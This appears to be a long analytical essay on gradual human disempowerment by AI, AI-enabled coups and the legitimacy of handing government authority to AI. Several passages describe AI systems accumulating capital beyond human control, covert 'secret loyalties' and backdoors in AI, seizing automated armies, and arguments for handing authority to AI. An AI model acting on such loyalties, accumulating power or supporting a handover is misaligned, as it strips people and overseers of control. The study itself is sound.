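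Others have proposed further steps in this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI may replace unaided workers first, even if the teams' work reflects human values less faithfully. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) adds that people delegate to AI because it is faster, after which their skills decline and resistance becomes harder.

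Davidson asked why the same connections wouldn't keep things good if they start out good. People who still had money could use it to support politicians and writers who served them. This is a serious gap in the argument, because mutual reinforcement can amplify change in either direction, so something else has to start the decline. Falling wages could start it, and Davidson conceded that ordinary economic competition could also make handing power to AI culturally attractive before people became poor.

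Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related sociological criticism that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political conflict and people's ability to reconsider. He expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to provoke upheaval that could stop, reverse or redirect AI's spread. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise points out that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI.

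Kulveit's own historical comparison gives Jedlička some support. Kulveit likened future humans to the British monarch, in whose name officials collect taxes that the monarch no longer controls. A reader replied that English kings hardly lost their power unnoticed, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. But those kings resisted and were still defeated. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a struggle rather than a smooth decline, but he doesn't establish that people would win.

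### A personal AI for everyone

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in an online discussion with Kulveit and colleagues that the danger would largely disappear if engineers could cheaply make each AI faithful to the person it served. People would ask their AI whether a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless, and choose another if it said yes. He thought some people might still use AI to seize power from others, but he saw no reason why humans as a whole would lose it.

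One of the paper's authors called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. The authors do recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes how these delegates could help consumers, for example by comparing prices, spotting deceptive offers and negotiating with a company's own AI. This would work best if everyone had a delegate about as capable as the company's.

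The replies to Greenblatt identify three ways in which a faithful personal AI might not be enough:

- **Races that nobody can leave alone.** Every company's AI might advise its owner that all companies would be better off slowing down, yet each company could still lose by slowing down first. If half the decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues.
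- **AI that serves institutions.** Companies and ministries deploy much of the AI that matters, and Kulveit expects them to align it with the institution rather than with any person in it. Chief executives and prime ministers, he argues, already serve their organisations as much as they direct them.
- **People who don't want good advice.** Steve Byrnes calls this the "conservation of wisdom". An official who cares mainly about avoiding embarrassment will ask an AI how to follow a bad rule to the letter, and a faithful AI will explain how.

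Greenblatt answered that shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power, so at least some of them would ask the right questions and act on the answers. This is a convincing argument that a small elite would keep control, but it is much less reassuring for everyone else, because nearly all people would still lose control if only a few hundred well-advised people kept it. Davidson similarly guessed that, if engineers solved alignment, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

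### Living on capital

Davidson's main economic objection was that people could stop earning wages and still own the economy. If AI systems received no wages, all income would come from capital and go to human owners, whose AIs could invest it for them. If AI systems earned significant wages, governments could tax them. He saw no competitive reason for AI systems to own anything, because a person can let an AI make as much money as possible and still keep the proceeds.

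Kulveit replied that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Another participant added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. An economy of pensioners would therefore depend even more on the state remaining honest. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. People could miss out again if they owned the wrong things. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one participant observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, a barrier that ends once a company lists its shares. Another replied that such barriers would restrict AI investors at least as much, so they favoured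 rich humans over AIs.

Growiec and colleagues show that the present distribution of capital would do little to protect most people. They cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and over 0.9 for ownership of public shares, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. If labour's share of income fell to zero, income would become as unequal as ownership. One remedy they favour is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake that they can't sell or add to.

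Their model also includes a case in which managers, under pressure to increase profits, let AI systems control and reinvest what the systems earn. Even if the AI systems respected every human property right, the capital they controlled would grow faster than human-owned capital, and the human share of the economy would gradually vanish. Davidson's objection fails in this case, but only because people have first let AI keep what it earns. The law could forbid that, although a ban would be harder to maintain if other countries allowed it.

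### A smaller share of a larger world

People's share of wealth could shrink toward zero even as they grow richer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people start with 99% of all wealth and AI systems control the other 1%. People's wealth grows by 5% a year, and the AI systems' wealth grows by 15%. After 50 years, people would be about 11 times richer and own half of everything. After 100 years, they would be about 130 times richer than at the start and own roughly 1%.

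Matthew Barnett, who wrote the essay on falling wages, replied to Kulveit and colleagues two days after their paper's release, arguing that such a decline could be good. He compared it to the Industrial Revolution, when aristocrats lost relative power without necessarily living any worse, and most other people gained. He added that AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. He thought people could live off their property as retired people do now, and the law could protect them. He argued that an individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet doesn't usually live in fear of it.

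The comparison with retired people is less reassuring than it seems. Judges, police officers and voters protect pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have no such reason to protect human property, so protection would depend on how people had designed them and whether people could still enforce the law. Some goods, such as land, are also fixed in supply, so owners who were a million times richer could still outbid people who were 130 times richer.

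Others object that comfort is the wrong test. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* accepts that governments could give everyone a generous income from AI, but warns that people could no longer rise far above where they started through their own efforts. Existing inequalities of power might then become permanent. The aristocrats' decline also helped other people gain a say in government. If power passed from people to AI, human self-government would instead shrink, and only someone who gave substantial weight to AI systems' interests could count this as similar progress.

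*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI agents whose goals overlap with people's to varying degrees. When the overlap is large enough, the agents increase human prosperity. Below a critical level, they consume more resources than they return and crowd out human consumption. What the paper calls the successor view counts the agents' consumption as valuable in itself. On that view the same shift could be an improvement, and economic data can't settle whether the view is right.

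How bad a relative decline would be also depends on how far it went and whether people could reverse it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes several senses in which humanity could lose power, and concludes that the most radical would require extremely powerful AI, for which the case is still speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki measure how much influence people have at a given moment separately from the chance that they will lose it permanently. People who owned 1% of the world's wealth but still ran the courts and could shut down an AI-run business could regain influence. If they had lost those powers too, they would keep their wealth only as long as the AI systems, or whoever commanded them, let them.

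## Power that no longer needs people's cooperation

The influence that most people lose may pass to other people rather than to machines. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could command the systems that had taken over everyone else's work, and then rule without the consent of people whose help they no longer needed. Ball considers this the greatest long-run danger because he thinks rulers have always had practical reasons to seek consent.

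### Ball's argument

In August 2026, Ball based his argument on David Hume's remark that rulers have only popular opinion to support them. No king could overpower a million subjects alone. He needed soldiers and police officers to enforce his orders, officials to administer them, and taxpayers to fund it all. Any of them could refuse, so rulers had to bargain with them, and Ball thinks the modern state grew out of that bargaining.

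AI could remove each of these needs. Machines could replace soldiers and police, software could do much of the ministries' work, and data centres could supply the revenue. Ball argues that a ruler who had all of this might no longer have to bargain with the public.

Elections could continue without deciding who holds power. Today, a president who loses an election and refuses to leave will fail if soldiers ignore the president's orders and civil servants take instructions from the winner. If machines did those jobs and obeyed whoever held the access codes, a president with the codes could stay even after officials counted the votes honestly. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for limits that exist only on paper.

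A government might automate some of these functions long before the others. If it had plentiful revenue from AI but a human army, it would still have to keep its soldiers loyal. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police come from the same population that a government may order them to suppress, and that they can refuse. Automated force is probably the most dangerous of the changes on its own, because a government could use it to compel the workers and taxpayers it still needed.

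### The "silent consensus"

According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball said in his October lecture that the people who build AI share the "silent consensus" because they think the displacement of people is inevitable, not because they think it is good. This belief could do harm even if it were false, because engineers and officials who expect people to lose control anyway have little reason to design institutions that would prevent it.

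Emergencies leave them little time for such work. Ball gave the lecture during what some called "Black October", when AI systems were finding serious flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. He expects much of AI policy to be made in response to one urgent problem after another.

As evidence against inevitability, Ball argued that someone with the consensus view five or ten years ago, told what AI can do now, would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about the speed of change, but it also weakens his own warning, at least for the near future. If employers still need people, governments can still tax wages and must still worry about strikes. Current unemployment is also poor evidence about what happens later. In the economic model by Growiec and colleagues, labour keeps a stable share of income until AI can do every essential task.

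People in the industry disagree about whether the consensus exists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, disavowed it. Mowshowitz also quotes a post by roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who came closer to confirming it. Roon wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations end up hastening the arrival of advanced AI whatever their original goals.

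Ball also works for OpenAI, which has an interest in the question. He joined in June 2026 to build a team that would shape its policy on advanced AI, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Criticism of handovers hurts Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and Mowshowitz says the attack on Anthropic's supposed views comes largely from OpenAI. Ball's principle that collective action should be as narrow and modest as possible would suit a company that wanted light regulation. But he also writes that no company or oligopoly should control the economy, and OpenAI is an obvious candidate for such control. Lovely thinks the quarrel between executives hardly matters, since all their companies are in the same race. Ball's job is a good reason to compare his argument about soldiers and taxpayers with work from outside OpenAI, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

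### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Davidson, who thought an extreme concentration of power much likelier than the disempowerment of everyone, has also studied how a small group could take power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identify three risk factors:

- **AI that is loyal to a leader.** The head of a government or an army could replace human staff with AI systems that obey that person even when the orders are illegal.
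- **Secret loyalties.** Someone who helps to build a system could make it covertly serve them, in a way that inspectors would find hard to detect.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

All three reduce the number of people who must join a plot. Traditional coups require many human conspirators, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes, and each of them might talk. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each conspirator independently has a 2% chance of exposing the plan. A plot with 200 members then has about a 2% chance of staying secret (0.98²⁰⁰), while a plot with five has about a 90% chance.

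*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical company executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to an unreleased AI system. Without outside oversight, they could eventually start using it to gain power for themselves. A regulator who examined models only at release would miss this. A mild form of exclusive access already exists. Mills, quoted by Mowshowitz, reported in November 2026 that leading companies were developing models that some employees considered too powerful ever to release.

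Plotters could also try to seize an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including cyberattacks, backdoors and hidden instructions from insiders. The plotters could be a foreign enemy, employees of the company that built the systems, or leaders already in office. Better computer security would help against foreign enemies and employees, but a leader in office already has the authority to give orders. Preventing a coup by such a leader would require AI that refuses illegal commands, or people with the power to block them. Armies still depend on human soldiers, so the seizure of an automated army remains a forecast. Secret loyalties in AI systems are a more immediate concern, because a developer would have to build them in before the army or ministry bought the system.

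One country or company could also become dominant without a coup. Suppose two countries follow the same path of economic growth, and one is two years ahead. If their economies double every 20 years, the leader is always about 7% richer. If AI speeds up growth until their economies double every year, the same lead makes it four times as rich. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation in its favour. The arithmetic assumes that the follower stays two years behind, but it might catch up by copying or buying the leader's technology.

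### A state too strong or too weak for liberty

Spreading AI's power as widely as possible could leave a state too weak to protect its citizens. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the argument of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor". The corridor lies between a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. Governments and private groups both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor only while each can restrain the other.

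New technology can upset this balance. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Van Noort, who argued that factory employment made democracy more likely because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democratic governments adapted to the workers' new strength with social security and formal collective bargaining. This history supports Ball's view that people gained political power partly from their place in the economy. It also suggests they could lose some of that power if employers no longer needed them.

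AI could push a country towards despotism by making it easier for the state to monitor people. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they keep registers of births and demand financial reports. AI could analyse far more information in real time and predict what individuals will do. At present, slow administration limits what a government can do with such knowledge. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used software to correctly identify fraudulent firms but had no clear process for acting on the results. AI officials could act on every warning the same day, which would be welcome in fraud cases but frightening if the government's target were an opposition party.

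AI could also leave the state too weak. If capable systems spread widely, private groups could each direct thousands of AI agents and outcompete government institutions. The state might then lose both its authority and its ability to enforce the law. Ball shares this concern and rejects the most radical decentralisation. He writes that the balance of power would also be wrong if any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people.

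The two dangers make it hard to decide who should have access to the most powerful models. Limiting them to the government and a few approved companies would make private attacks less likely, but that exclusive access could also help a small group seize power. Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may justify some limits. They also say that the right balance depends on a country's history, culture and economy, so a legislature could use their framework to identify the trade-off but not to resolve it. The framework would also be hard to disprove, since it could explain a state that became stronger as easily as one that collapsed.

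### Testing the argument on oil states

Part of Ball's argument has a precedent. Governments that earn enough from oil don't need to tax their citizens much, just as a future government might fund itself from the output of data centres. If rulers answer to the people who fund them, oil wealth should make them less accountable to their citizens.

Some of the evidence supports this prediction. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), the political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also discusses the literature's weaknesses and unresolved puzzles.

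Haber and Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2009). Earlier studies had mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. But Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. In the 2011 journal version, Haber and Menaldo call this the most serious source of bias in the earlier work.

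They therefore assembled historical data going back to 1800 and studied how each country changed over time. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, describe their models as having country and year fixed effects. In simplified form, such a model is

*D*ᵢₜ = *βR*ᵢₜ + *α*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

where *D* is how democratic country *i* is in year *t*, and *R* is its reliance on natural resources. The term *α* absorbs everything permanent about the country, such as its geography, and *γ* absorbs whatever affected all countries that year, such as a world war. The remaining variation is *e*. If resources undermined democracy, *β* would be negative. Haber and Menaldo found that when countries came to depend more on resources, their democracies did not weaken and their transitions from authoritarian rule were no less complete.

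Andersen and Ross answered that two centuries of data can hide a change partway through. They argued that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that foreign companies had collected. If they are right, the effect depends on who controls the money. That fits Ball's argument and suggests that a government that owned its country's data centres would be more dangerous than one that taxed many competing owners.

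Oil money probably helps some dictators stay in power, though the dispute over methods leaves the size of the effect uncertain. There is much less reason to think it destroys established democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one.

Oil states are also an incomplete test, because their rulers still need people. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off much of the Shah's revenue, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. A ruler with automated oilfields and an automated army would have faced neither problem, so the record of oil states may understate the danger Ball describes. But AI revenue could give outsiders more leverage than oil does, since a ruler who depended on imported chips would need the supplier's goodwill.

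### Trusting one group to get ahead

Some people hope to avoid these dangers by having a responsible group build the most powerful AI first. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open a strategy called "Plan C". In it, companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When their AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

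Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* on 28 November 2026. He compared it with an openly domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur. Alexander's version is far more thoughtful, but Buterin thinks the two plans are essentially the same, because in both a group decides that it is good and should therefore get dangerous power before anyone else.

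Buterin based his objection on a distinction that Alexander himself had drawn years earlier. Honest debate tends to favour people who are right, because they can usually offer better evidence, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. A race for powerful AI resembles violence in this respect, since a lead helps a group with bad aims as much as one with good aims. Buterin also suspects that in a typical conflict both sides have good grounds for thinking they are right. He would prefer people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, though he claims only medium confidence in his argument.

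Alexander's side can reasonably reply that if somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, a careful company that drops out may let a careless one win, and that Buterin's rule offers little protection against people who ignore it. But Plan C would give a handful of people exclusive access to the most powerful system in the world, and everyone else would have to trust their good intentions. That handful would also decide for themselves which companies counted as careful and when the danger was great enough to pause. Giving courts, legislators or rival companies the power from the start to inspect and stop the project would answer much of this objection, though each inspection could use up some of the lead the plan depends on.

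## Why good decisions may not make a government legitimate

Many philosophers think everyone else would have grounds for complaint even if the companies in Alexander's plan meant well and their AI governed wisely. They hold that the right to rule depends on how rulers reach decisions and who is accountable for them, as well as on the results. The agency-first view requires some version of this claim, because if good results were enough, a capable and well-aligned AI could earn the right to govern by governing well.

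### Reasons that citizens can check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues that anyone who governs others must justify three things: what they use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to use it. Good results justify only the first. To use power properly, rulers must stay within limits, follow rules that people can learn in advance, treat like cases alike, and face challenges from people who can eventually replace them. Their right to rule must come from the people they govern, through a democratic process.

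Citizens must also be able to find out whether rulers meet these conditions. Lazar compares authorising a government to giving consent, which counts for little if a person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. He imagines a town whose computer picks 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't tell her from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has given her no authority, even though the residents agreed to appoint constables.

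On this account, rulers owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the person a decision affects. If an office uses a secret method to pay a claimant the right amount, her fellow citizens lose something even if she loses nothing, because the office acts on their authority and they can't check what it does. A duty to the community is lighter in one way, because officials needn't explain every decision as long as they could do so on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen could follow.

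Officials could therefore use AI without explaining its every calculation. They would have to disclose which rule it applied, what evidence it used, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people designed and approved it. Lazar's example of a failure is online copyright. Governments made platforms responsible for removing pirated material, and the platforms built filters that remove too much, to limit their costs and legal risk. In his view, the platforms are rewriting copyright law, which nobody authorised them to do.

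Many people would rather have an accurate decision than an explained one. A sensible patient would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can verify the drug, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who share their goals. But a court that detains a defendant before trial because software predicts another arrest will never learn whether the prediction was right. The reply is convincing, but it implies that officials owe less explanation where they can test an AI's decisions thoroughly and nobody's interests conflict. Lazar also assumes that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, and someone who sees the state as a provider of services may disagree.

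### Why knowing best gives nobody the right to rule

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that people should be in charge because they know best. A surgeon may know what a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund argues that expertise can't be that basis while people can reasonably dispute who the experts are. Even if the pope knew God's will, it might still be wrong to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund disregards objections from people who are crazy or vicious, but not from people who are merely mistaken.

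Estlund doesn't think fair procedure is enough either. Tossing a coin between two candidates would be perfectly fair, since no citizen would have more influence than any other. People want more from an election because they think voters' judgement is better than chance. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jury's verdict binds a jailer even when it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the right answer by a method people can accept. Similarly, a tax law can bind someone it overcharges, provided she had a chance to object and the injustice isn't too great.

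Estlund's earlier essay *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) tests this approach on John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps people rule wisely. But educated people may also share class or racial prejudices that cancel out the benefit, so a reasonable person can reject their claim to extra power. People could have the same doubt about an AI whose training might have biased it in ways nobody had detected.

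In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan replies that citizens have a right to competent rulers, and that restricting the vote to politically competent people would be less unjust than letting everyone vote. He concedes that such a system also seems to fail the test of general acceptability. Another critique, *Estlund on Epistocracy*, maintains that Estlund's argument doesn't defeat every case for rule by people who know more.

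Advanced AI makes that criticism more pressing. Estlund's case depends on a conjecture that reasonable people could never all agree that a given undemocratic arrangement would produce more just results. If an AI had publicly forecast tax receipts better than any human team for twenty years, it might become unreasonable to deny that it was the better forecaster. Estlund also holds that authority can bind people who never accepted it, if they would have been wrong to refuse. A defender of a handover could likewise argue that people would be wrong to refuse a proven AI.

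The best answer is that many political choices, unlike forecasts, can't be scored against what happens. No record of past results can establish how much a country should spend on pensions rather than schools, because people disagree about what would count as a good result. Estlund's argument may therefore apply to fewer decisions as AI improves, whereas Lazar's doesn't depend on doubt about who knows best.

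### Shutting citizens out of a system that works

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. This can happen without machines seizing power. He illustrates it with an Amazon warehouse. People used to store books with books and appliances with appliances, so anyone could learn the layout. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to wherever there is space. The warehouse wastes less and the workers know what the system is for, but they can't find an item unless the software plans their route.

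Danaher fears that government could lose legitimacy as it relies more on algorithms. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people take part and understand what is happening, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. This could happen even if the algorithms make no mistakes. Officials may adopt each one because it is faster and more accurate, until the systems together are too complex for anyone to follow.

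Danaher doubts that the usual remedy, human review, would work. Reviewers can't second-guess a method that nobody can interpret. If only specialists can interpret it, courts and citizens must take their word for it, so experts rule instead of algorithms. Giving every citizen a personal AI might not help either. Danaher cites chess teams of people and computers, in which a top player could be a handicap because she was too inclined to overrule the machine. A citizen who did best by deferring to her assistant would get good advice without taking any more part in the decision.

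Danaher doesn't want to ban such systems. They can catch tax evaders that understaffed agencies miss, and a carefully built one may be less biased than the officials it replaces. He judges legitimacy by both procedures and results, so he would weigh the loss of understanding against these gains. This leaves unclear when a government would stop being legitimate, especially since few taxpayers understand the tax code now. Danaher calls today's reliance on experts a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and he thinks data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

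Lazar and Danaher disagree mostly about which explanations are achievable. Both would reject a tax office that told citizens only that its software finds likely evaders. Danaher thinks letting citizens examine the factors behind the selection would be exceptionally hard, while Lazar thinks the explanations he asks for are already technically possible. On either view, the benefits office with nine officials fails however accurate its drafts are, because nobody there can give the woman with the back injury a real reason or a fresh decision.

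### What automation did in Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The Robodebt scheme took their yearly pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and treated a mismatch as evidence of overpayment. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging would show her earning $1,000 in each of those fortnights. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, the scheme would calculate that it had overpaid her by $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in all, though she owed nothing. AIhub's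 *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that the scheme left it to the accused to prove they had reported their income correctly.

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Department of Social Services warned early in 2015 that the law might have to change. On 20 February, the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this. The commission found that the proposal later sent to cabinet was misleading.

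According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely by averaging until November 2019. It did so despite numerous tribunal decisions against the method, Community Legal Centres Australia reports in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

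Automation caused only part of this.

| What went wrong | What officials contributed | What automation contributed |
|---|---|---|
| False debts | Chose averaging, which anyone could have done by hand | Applied it to far more people |
| No legal basis | Went ahead without changing the law | Nothing |
| No checking | Took staff out of calculating and sending debts | Let demands go out without staff |
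| Years of delay | Carried on after losing tribunal cases | Kept producing debts while individual appeals went on |

Staff did the work when the Robodebt scheme began in 2015, and the online version followed in 2016, according to BTW Media. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the aim was to carry out as many interventions in a week as had been usual in a year. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". But staff who had to follow the same rule would have sent the same false demands more slowly. Staff with the time and authority to ask for payslips and drop a case would have helped.

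Robodebt supports Lazar's argument better than Danaher's. It didn't use AI, and its method can be explained in one sentence. Lazar notes that an explanation of its decisions revealed a rule that the system should not have applied. The commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language and to publish the rules for independent experts to examine, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. But explanations do little if officials can ignore them, as they ignored the tribunal. Robodebt also doesn't show whether an accurate system could be legitimate, because its decisions were bad as well as unaccountable.

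### Accepting a decision without being bound by it

People seem to dislike the idea of AI ruling alone but not of AI advising politicians. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 572 people judged decision-making by EU politicians alone, by AI alone, or by the two together. They rated politicians alone best at letting citizens take part (input legitimacy). Their ratings of the process and the results did not differ between politicians alone and politicians working with AI. They tended to consider AI alone illegitimate in all three respects. With about 190 people judging each arrangement, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, so using AI as an adviser might still make decision-making seem modestly less legitimate.

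People may also accept a policy because it has the form of law. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that legality made policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was true even of policies as controversial as online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect than legality.

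This kind of approval doesn't give anyone a way to challenge the censors. An AI government could win such approval by publishing tidy rules and still answer to no one. People may also reject a legitimate decision, as election losers sometimes do. Acceptance still makes governing easier, as Scharpf observed. But participants in a survey experiment have little at stake and might answer differently if an AI had just cut their benefits.

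### What makes courts and central banks revocable

Democracies already leave important decisions to unelected people. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and argue that a well-functioning representative democracy itself produces a kind of rule by the knowledgeable that avoids the usual objections to such rule. If a parliament can let economists set interest rates, it might seem equally free to let an AI set them.

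The Bank of England is a useful comparison. Its committee sets interest rates, but the elected government sets the inflation target. The committee publishes its votes and the minutes of its meetings, and the governor must write an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can give the Bank directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, though these lapse unless Parliament approves them. Parliament could also end the arrangement by an ordinary vote. Many economists outside the Bank understand its work well enough to criticise it or do it themselves.

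Courts are hard to overrule, but judges publish their reasons, higher courts can reverse them, and legislators can rewrite most of the laws that judges apply. Some delegated powers are much harder to take back. The European Central Bank's independence, for example, rests on a treaty that EU countries can change only unanimously, and critics have a fair complaint about that. This flaw in the bank's design doesn't justify giving AI systems power that is equally hard to revoke.

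An AI could meet several of these conditions. Legislators could give it a narrow task, publish its instructions, and let its authority expire unless they renewed it. Replacing software may be easier than removing a judge. American regulators already apply some of these checks to the AI devices that doctors use. Rost rates the Food and Drug Administration's accountability as strong, because the agency reviews devices before sale, collects reports of harm and can withdraw authorisation. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices. None used generative AI, and the agency's reviewers could still assess how most performed.

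Oversight assumes, as Rost observes, that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. This is the harder condition to meet, though democracies can usually take it for granted with human experts. If an AI set interest rates by a method that no economist could follow, Parliament would keep the legal power to dismiss it but would struggle to tell when to use that power. Inflation figures would help little, because they respond slowly to interest rates and are affected by many other things. A second AI could check the first, but Parliament would then need a reason to trust the second that didn't come from yet another AI. Delegation to AI is easiest to defend where people can check the results for themselves or human experts can still follow the method.

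### Building transformative AI without public authorisation

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, apply the demand for authorisation to AI companies. They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for private companies to pursue AGI unilaterally. They argue that no board of directors can represent everyone whose life AGI would change. Laws such as SB 53 impose safeguards on development, but Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide first whether to build AGI at all. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose.

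Consultation wouldn't satisfy Lazar and Pascal. A company that invites the public's views still decides which questions are open, and they expect investors to prevail when profit and the public interest conflict. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly argues that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, can improve how Meta uses its power over public speech but can't justify Meta having that power. If the public did choose to develop AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a large development programme, run purely in the public interest, alongside private research.

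A company could reply that it is exercising an ordinary freedom. Nobody voted on the printing press or the smartphone, and legislators who leave AI development legal have arguably permitted it. Lazar's theory makes this reply harder to dismiss, because it demands authorisation most strictly from those who govern, and a company training a model isn't yet governing anyone. Lazar and Pascal have a better case where building the system would make a decision for everyone that later legislators couldn't undo. A parliament can ban a harmful app a year after its release, but it may be unable to stop a system that improves itself faster than people can respond. Legislators' failure to ban such a system in advance is therefore weak evidence that the public has agreed to it.

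Even an explicit vote might not make building AGI legitimate. The United States Congress could authorise a company to build it, but AGI would also change the lives of people in Kenya or Brazil, who don't elect Congress. An international agreement would include the governments of more of the people affected, although some of those governments would have no democratic authority.

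## The case for and against handing authority to AI

Handing authority to AI would require much more from the public than allowing AGI to be built, because people would also give up the final say over what happened afterwards. The best-known defender of a handover is Scott Alexander, whose essay "Against Against Handover" came out in October 2026. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that Alexander separates two ideas critics often confuse. Successionism is the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth, even at humans' expense, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, puts human interests first and holds that aligned AIs in control might serve them best.

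### Government as a service

The case for handing authority to AI rests on the view that the state is a means of protecting individuals and helping them live as they choose. If an AI could do this better, people would have no reason to keep the job in human hands for its own sake. Each citizen might also give up little political power. An American voter casts one of about 150 million votes for president, and hers almost never changes the result. Under a benevolent AI, she could lose that vote but gain decades of life, a secure income and protection from corrupt police. She might have more control over her own life, even though citizens could no longer direct their society together.

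Current political arrangements also fall short of self-rule. Many people live under governments they can't remove, and one leader can start a nuclear war that kills people in countries with no say in it. Anyone who objects that nobody authorised an AI to hold such power must also explain who authorised the people who hold it now. These facts are a good argument for restraining those people, but they don't show that an AI should replace them.

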